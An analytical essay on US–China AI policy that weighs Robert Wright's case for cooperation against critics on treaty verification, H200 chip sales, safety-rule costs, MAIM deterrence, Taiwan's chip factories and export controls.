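But several trends make monitoring harder. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so any limit on computation would have to fall over time and cover smaller and smaller sites. Models now do much of their learning by attempting problems over and over, which looks a lot like ordinary use from the outside. China is also building its own chip industry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks it is probably many years behind, but the more chips China makes, the more a treaty would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

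Another difficulty for Wright is that verification is weakest for the dangers that make his case for international rules so persuasive. His two standard examples are an engineered virus and a self-copying hacking system. Both might need only a finished model and a modest number of chips, whereas the rules that look easiest to verify are limits on giant training runs. Rules on training could still help by requiring developers to test a powerful model before anyone can copy it. Once it has been copied, no inspectorate could watch every computer on which it might run.

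A good monitoring system would also be dangerous. When Rozenshtein suspected that Wright's proposals amounted to world government, Wright replied that concentrated power is a danger within countries too. Governments need some authority over AI, he said, but a president with too much control over it could become a tyrant. He said one virtue of having Donald Trump in office is that it makes people notice this. An agency that could inspect every data centre on earth, and perhaps disable the chips, would tempt anyone who wanted that kind of control. Two national teams that check each other's sites would suit Wright's preference for decentralised governance better than a single global agency.

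### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, this took a year of slow, difficult diplomacy. A meeting of officials in Geneva earlier in 2024 had stalled. Labenz called the agreement the least one could hope for from sensible leaders. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as an area for cooperation, but no talks followed.

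In 2026, the two governments launched a dialogue on AI risks after the Beijing summit in May, and in September, after Xi visited Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the September summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the smaller steps were important. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are nearly identical. They commit the governments to "exchange views on risks and benefits" but to nothing that would need verifying. By November 11, Bessent was saying that the new dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

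Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions. The next day Bessent announced that they had nonetheless agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement's scope is unclear from his account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), where he refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. Either version would be very hard to verify, because an inspector might confirm that an officer had pressed the button but could hardly know whether the officer had thought about it or simply done what the machine recommended.

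Some Americans would like the talks to stay this modest. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published before the Beijing summit, supported talks but said negotiators should avoid binding commitments "at all costs," and gave the Moscow–Washington hotline as its model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also preferred an exchange of technical practices to anything like arms control. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which like the other two was not a response to Wright, went further and proposed that the September talks consider slowing the most advanced AI.

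The talks don't settle Wright's dispute with the sceptics, because both sides would have predicted roughly what happened. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders reached their agreement anyway, so rivals can evidently make some deals. But Wright expects rivalry to permit only a few narrow deals, and the sceptics expect the same because they think nothing bigger can be verified. A trial in which each country let the other's inspectors into a single data centre would be more informative. If it worked while the two governments were still competing over chips and Taiwan, the sceptics would have to explain why it couldn't be expanded, and Wright would have less reason to insist that friendship come first.

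## Would American restraint hand China the lead?

Even if inspectors could verify an AI agreement, Washington and Beijing might need years to negotiate one, and hawks worry about what China would do in the meantime. They expect AI to determine which country is richer and better armed. Many also think that once AI systems improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months could become permanent, so they consider anything that slows America or speeds up China reckless.

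Restraint can mean regulating American AI companies or letting China have more American chips, and the two have very different drawbacks. Wright favours the first and would offer the second as part of a bargain.

### The case against selling the chips

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Mowshowitz attacked the decision in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*. He wrote that America's greatest advantage in AI is its far larger supply of computing power, and that the country was about to sell much of that for "30 pieces of silver."

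The H200 is about six times as powerful as the best chip Washington had previously let China buy. Mowshowitz expected China to make nothing better before the end of 2027, and to make very few such chips even then. Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, so each one sold to China leaves one fewer for American buyers. China also has plenty of electricity, so with enough chips it could build more data centres than the United States. DeepSeek had already complained that a shortage of computing power was holding back its models.

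He saw almost no case for the other side. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argued that the sales would take money from Chinese chipmakers, pay for American research and keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. Mowshowitz replied that China would build up its own chip industry at full speed anyway, and that AI companies can move their models between different makers' chips without much trouble.

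How much of the lead was at stake depended on how many chips China bought. In *America's chip export controls are working*, published on Noahpinion, the economics blogger Noah Smith quoted an estimate that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Rush Doshi, a former White House official, had called the decision to allow the sales "possibly decisive in the AI race," but Carnegie itself thought the effect would depend on what the administration did next. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that the Commerce Department began approving sales case by case in 2026.

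The value of a lead also depends on how close superintelligence is, as suggested by the title of Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip controls*. If AI is an ordinary important technology, being a year behind is a commercial nuisance. AI's progress in 2026 has made that view harder to hold, which strengthens Mowshowitz's case.

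### What safety rules would cost

Regulating American companies is much cheaper. Scott Alexander, who also worries about AI safety and wants America to stay ahead, estimated the cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in late 2025. The leading American safety bills would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, compared with $25 billion or more to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the true cost closer to 1 percent of the training cost. He added another 1 percent for the next round of rules.

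He estimated that America had ten times China's computing power and that a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. The rules' 2 percent handicap would reduce that advantage to the equivalent of about 9.8 times. If time scales with the logarithm of computing power, this would shorten America's lead by three to six days.

Alexander compared this with an estimate of what would happen if Nvidia sold China a chip newer than the H200, as the administration had been considering. America's advantage in newly added computing power would fall from between ten and thirty times to about two times. On the same scale, a twofold advantage amounts to a lead of only four to seven months.

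These numbers are rough, but the gap between them is so wide that a tenfold error would not change the conclusion. The "But China!" argument fails against the rules that American legislators have proposed. It is a much stronger argument against selling chips, yet some people who use it to fight regulation, including David Sacks, supported the sales.

This only partly helps Wright's case, because he wants AI to slow down and these rules would hardly slow it. If America's lead was one to two years, a one-year pause that China did not join would use up at least half of that lead.

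### Does seeking supremacy make America safer?

In his reply to Mowshowitz in the NonZero Newsletter, Wright mostly challenges the goal rather than the chip figures. He thinks a struggle for supremacy rules out the cooperation that AI safety needs. He added that "things get fuzzy" when he asks supporters of chip controls what they would eventually do with the lead.

They do have one fairly definite answer, which Nathan Labenz put to Wright in The Cognitive Revolution in June 2026 as the best case for Anthropic's position, though it did not convince him. The argument is that making very powerful AI safe will be hard and may require help from AI that is itself powerful. A developer well ahead of its rivals could stop for perhaps three to six months at the critical moment, in 2028 or 2029, to make its AI safe, but one with rivals close behind could not.

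The argument that an American lead gives time for safety work is better than Wright allows, but it holds only if all the American companies pause together, a condition its supporters often leave out. Washington could require the pause, or the companies could agree to it themselves. If OpenAI and Anthropic are a few weeks apart, either would lose its place to the other long before it lost to a Chinese company, so neither can safely spend six months on caution alone. People who want a lead for the sake of safety therefore have a strong reason to support regulation at home, as Mowshowitz and Alexander do.

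This does not answer Wright's objection that China will act while America prepares to use its lead. According to Labenz, Mowshowitz himself thinks all the options are bad.

### Would the loser strike first?

Wright also fears that the country slightly behind would attack before the other could win. He told Rozenshtein that, as both countries approach superintelligence, a lead of two or three months could come to look enormous, and that the danger exists if both believe this, whether or not it is true.

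Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper behind this argument, drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to keep nuclear powers from attacking each other. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each country spies on the other's most advanced AI projects.
2. If one of them seems to be making a bid for dominance, the other can sabotage it. It might begin by secretly spoiling the training of a model, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres.
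3. Since AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect, each country expects that a bid for dominance would fail.
4. Neither of them therefore makes one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that something like this already exists but needs care to stay stable. They want each government to make clear in advance what it would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and let the other government see some of what happens inside them.

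Wright released a podcast interview with Hendrycks on the day the paper came out, and explained in the accompanying note, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, why he doubted the threat would keep the peace. Unlike a nuclear attack, a bid for AI dominance could be mistaken for an ordinary business expansion. MAIM would work only if each government usually knew what the other found threatening, and Wright thinks Washington is very bad at this. His example was the chip controls, which all three authors support. Americans regard them as defensive, but he suspects China finds them far more threatening than Washington realises. A year later, in *The future arrived this week* (2026), he added the danger of a false alarm. A country that knows its rival has an AI as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos may mistake an unexplained computer failure for an attack and respond.

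Wright could have taken his argument further. A country under nuclear deterrence can safely hold its fire for the time being, because it can still retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, it has to carry out the sabotage before its rival succeeds, so it may lose its chance if it waits too long. MAIM is therefore meant to keep the race stable through the threat of the same early strike that Wright fears.

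Hendrycks and his co-authors reasonably reply that the danger exists whether or not anyone names it, and that clear warnings and open data centres would reduce it. Wright wants those things too, but he doesn't show that relaxing chip controls would help. A closer race might make both countries, rather than just one, afraid of falling behind at the last moment. The strike becomes less likely if the two governments agree on limits or stop believing that the winner takes everything.

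The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the 2025 annual letter of Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology. Wang wrote that China was behind but not by years, and that its companies would probably follow soon after any American breakthrough. The United States did not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb for long either. If Wang is right, a lead in AI may not last long, so hawks have less to fear from a Chinese lead and China has less reason to attack.

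### Taiwan's chip factories

Wright's most original argument is that the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. He has made it since at least 2024, and in January 2025 he devoted a short video to it, *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China*.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips. A war over Taiwan would probably put TSMC's factories out of action, because the Americans might bomb them if they were losing, or the Dutch company that supplies the most advanced machines could stop servicing those machines. When China and the West both got their best chips from Taiwan, both stood to lose them in a war. Under the export controls, China can get the AI chips only on the black market, so it would lose less. "You can't argue with the game theory here," Wright told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution in 2024.

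Wright imagines Chinese leaders reconsidering an invasion every year, with one reason not to invade now weaker than it was. He does not claim that China would invade to get the chips or destroy the factories, but he thinks that if America seemed close to superintelligence, disabling the factories could become a goal in itself.

Labenz challenged this argument on the spot with a question from Mowshowitz. If Beijing expected superintelligence as soon as many Americans do, why would TSMC's factories still be standing, when they are so delicate that China could easily wreck them? Wright answered that an attack would bring sanctions on an already troubled economy and that China had many other reasons to hesitate. This is true, but it weakens his own argument, because if those other reasons are enough to protect the factories by themselves, access to AI chips was never a large part of what kept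 the peace.

Mowshowitz's own explanation was that China's leaders did not yet believe in superintelligence in their gut. As Labenz also concluded, that is hardly reassuring, since they may come to believe in it.

Wang points out that Beijing wanted Taiwan for some seventy years before anyone was talking about AI. This is a good answer to people in San Francisco who tell him that China wants the island for its chips, but it does little to counter Wright's argument that chips were a reason for China not to invade.

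Stronger objections to Wright's argument came up in an August 2025 discussion on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Jordan Schneider, the host, guessed that access to AI chips would rank about twelfth among a Chinese leader's concerns, behind things like the condition of the army and America's willingness to fight. Lennart Heim accepted the argument only "on the margin." Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, noted that most of the advanced chips China buys from Taiwan go into phones and computers. The controls do not stop those sales, so China would still lose a great deal if Taiwan's factories closed.

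Schneider also suggested that if AI gave American and Taiwanese forces a large advantage, Beijing might instead decide that it could not win and leave Taiwan alone. In the version of his essay that Asia Times published, Smith says he thinks this is the main reason to keep the lead.

Wright's argument has more support than he sometimes implies. He complained to Labenz in June 2026 that hardly anyone debates it. But almost a year earlier, Schneider had said that the technology analyst Ben Thompson was making the same case and that it had reached the administration and Congress. One of Mowshowitz's readers also replied to the H200 article by bringing up the American embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor.

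Wright is probably right that the controls, considered on their own, raise the risk of war, but wrong to treat the increase as obviously large. Nobody knows whether it outweighs the deterrent value of an American lead. Even a small increase in the chance of a war between nuclear powers would be serious, though, and defenders of the controls should take it into account.

Selling the chips again might not restore the old deterrent either, because China would have to be willing to depend on them. Within a week of Trump's announcement, Sacks said China was rejecting the H200 in favour of its own chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate among Chinese commentators over whether to buy the chips to move faster or forgo them for the sake of self-reliance.

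### Are the controls working?

Wright also argues that the controls are self-defeating because they push China to build its own chip industry, which will leave America with no leverage. Alexander thinks this is naive because China has wanted to be self-sufficient for decades and would take American chips while developing its own. Heim's view is between the two. He told ChinaTalk that American policy had pushed the Chinese company Huawei into making its own AI chips and that "there's no going back." He said the remaining question was how wide the gap would be in the meantime.

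The gap in AI chips between the United States and China was very wide in 2025. According to figures Heim and Miller discussed, Huawei was making about 200,000 AI chips that year, while the United States was getting around 10 million, most of them better than Huawei's. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary still thought China was probably many years behind in chips.

By late 2026 the best Chinese AI models trailed the best public American models by some months, although American companies also had stronger models they had not released. If having fifty times as many chips gives America a lead of only some months, the controls may look useless.

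But Chinese companies had found a way around the export controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Heim told ChinaTalk in 2025 that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was building many clusters of chips in Malaysia, where it could buy whatever it wanted. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies.

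The rule is only weeks old, so nobody knows yet how well it will work. But Chinese companies would have little reason to go abroad for Nvidia chips if they could get enough good ones at home. A shortage of chips still seems to be holding China back, and the controls can probably widen the gap if Washington enforces them. For now the evidence favours Mowshowitz, though Wright may still be right about the 2030s, when China's own factories could have caught up.

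### Trading the controls for cooperation

Wright seems to concede this point by proposing to relax the controls in return for Chinese help with international rules. China would give that help in exchange for chips only if it needed them, so the offer has value only if the controls work.

Wright can accept that without contradicting himself, since a policy can be dangerous to keep and still be useful in a negotiation. If China is gradually escaping the controls, that is also a reason to bargain soon. Some hawks are close to his position here. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, complained of the H200 decision that "we got nothing in exchange for this." Wright could have said the same, although he and McGuire would have asked China for very different things.

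Wright wants AI to advance more slowly, and he grants that selling advanced chips to China will probably speed it up. That is a reason to keep the export controls until China has agreed to real limits. But if the controls also make war more likely, waiting for a deal prolongs that danger, which is a reason to lift them now. Wright needs to say whether faster AI progress or the risk of war worries him more.

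The trade would also be lopsided, because China could stop cooperating at any time and the United States could not take back chips it had already shipped. Renting out computing power would suit Wright's purpose better than selling chips. Under the November rule, Washington could license Chinese companies to use chips in other countries for a few months at a time and renew the licences only while Beijing kept its promises. Neither government has proposed this, and in early December Congress was considering stricter controls.
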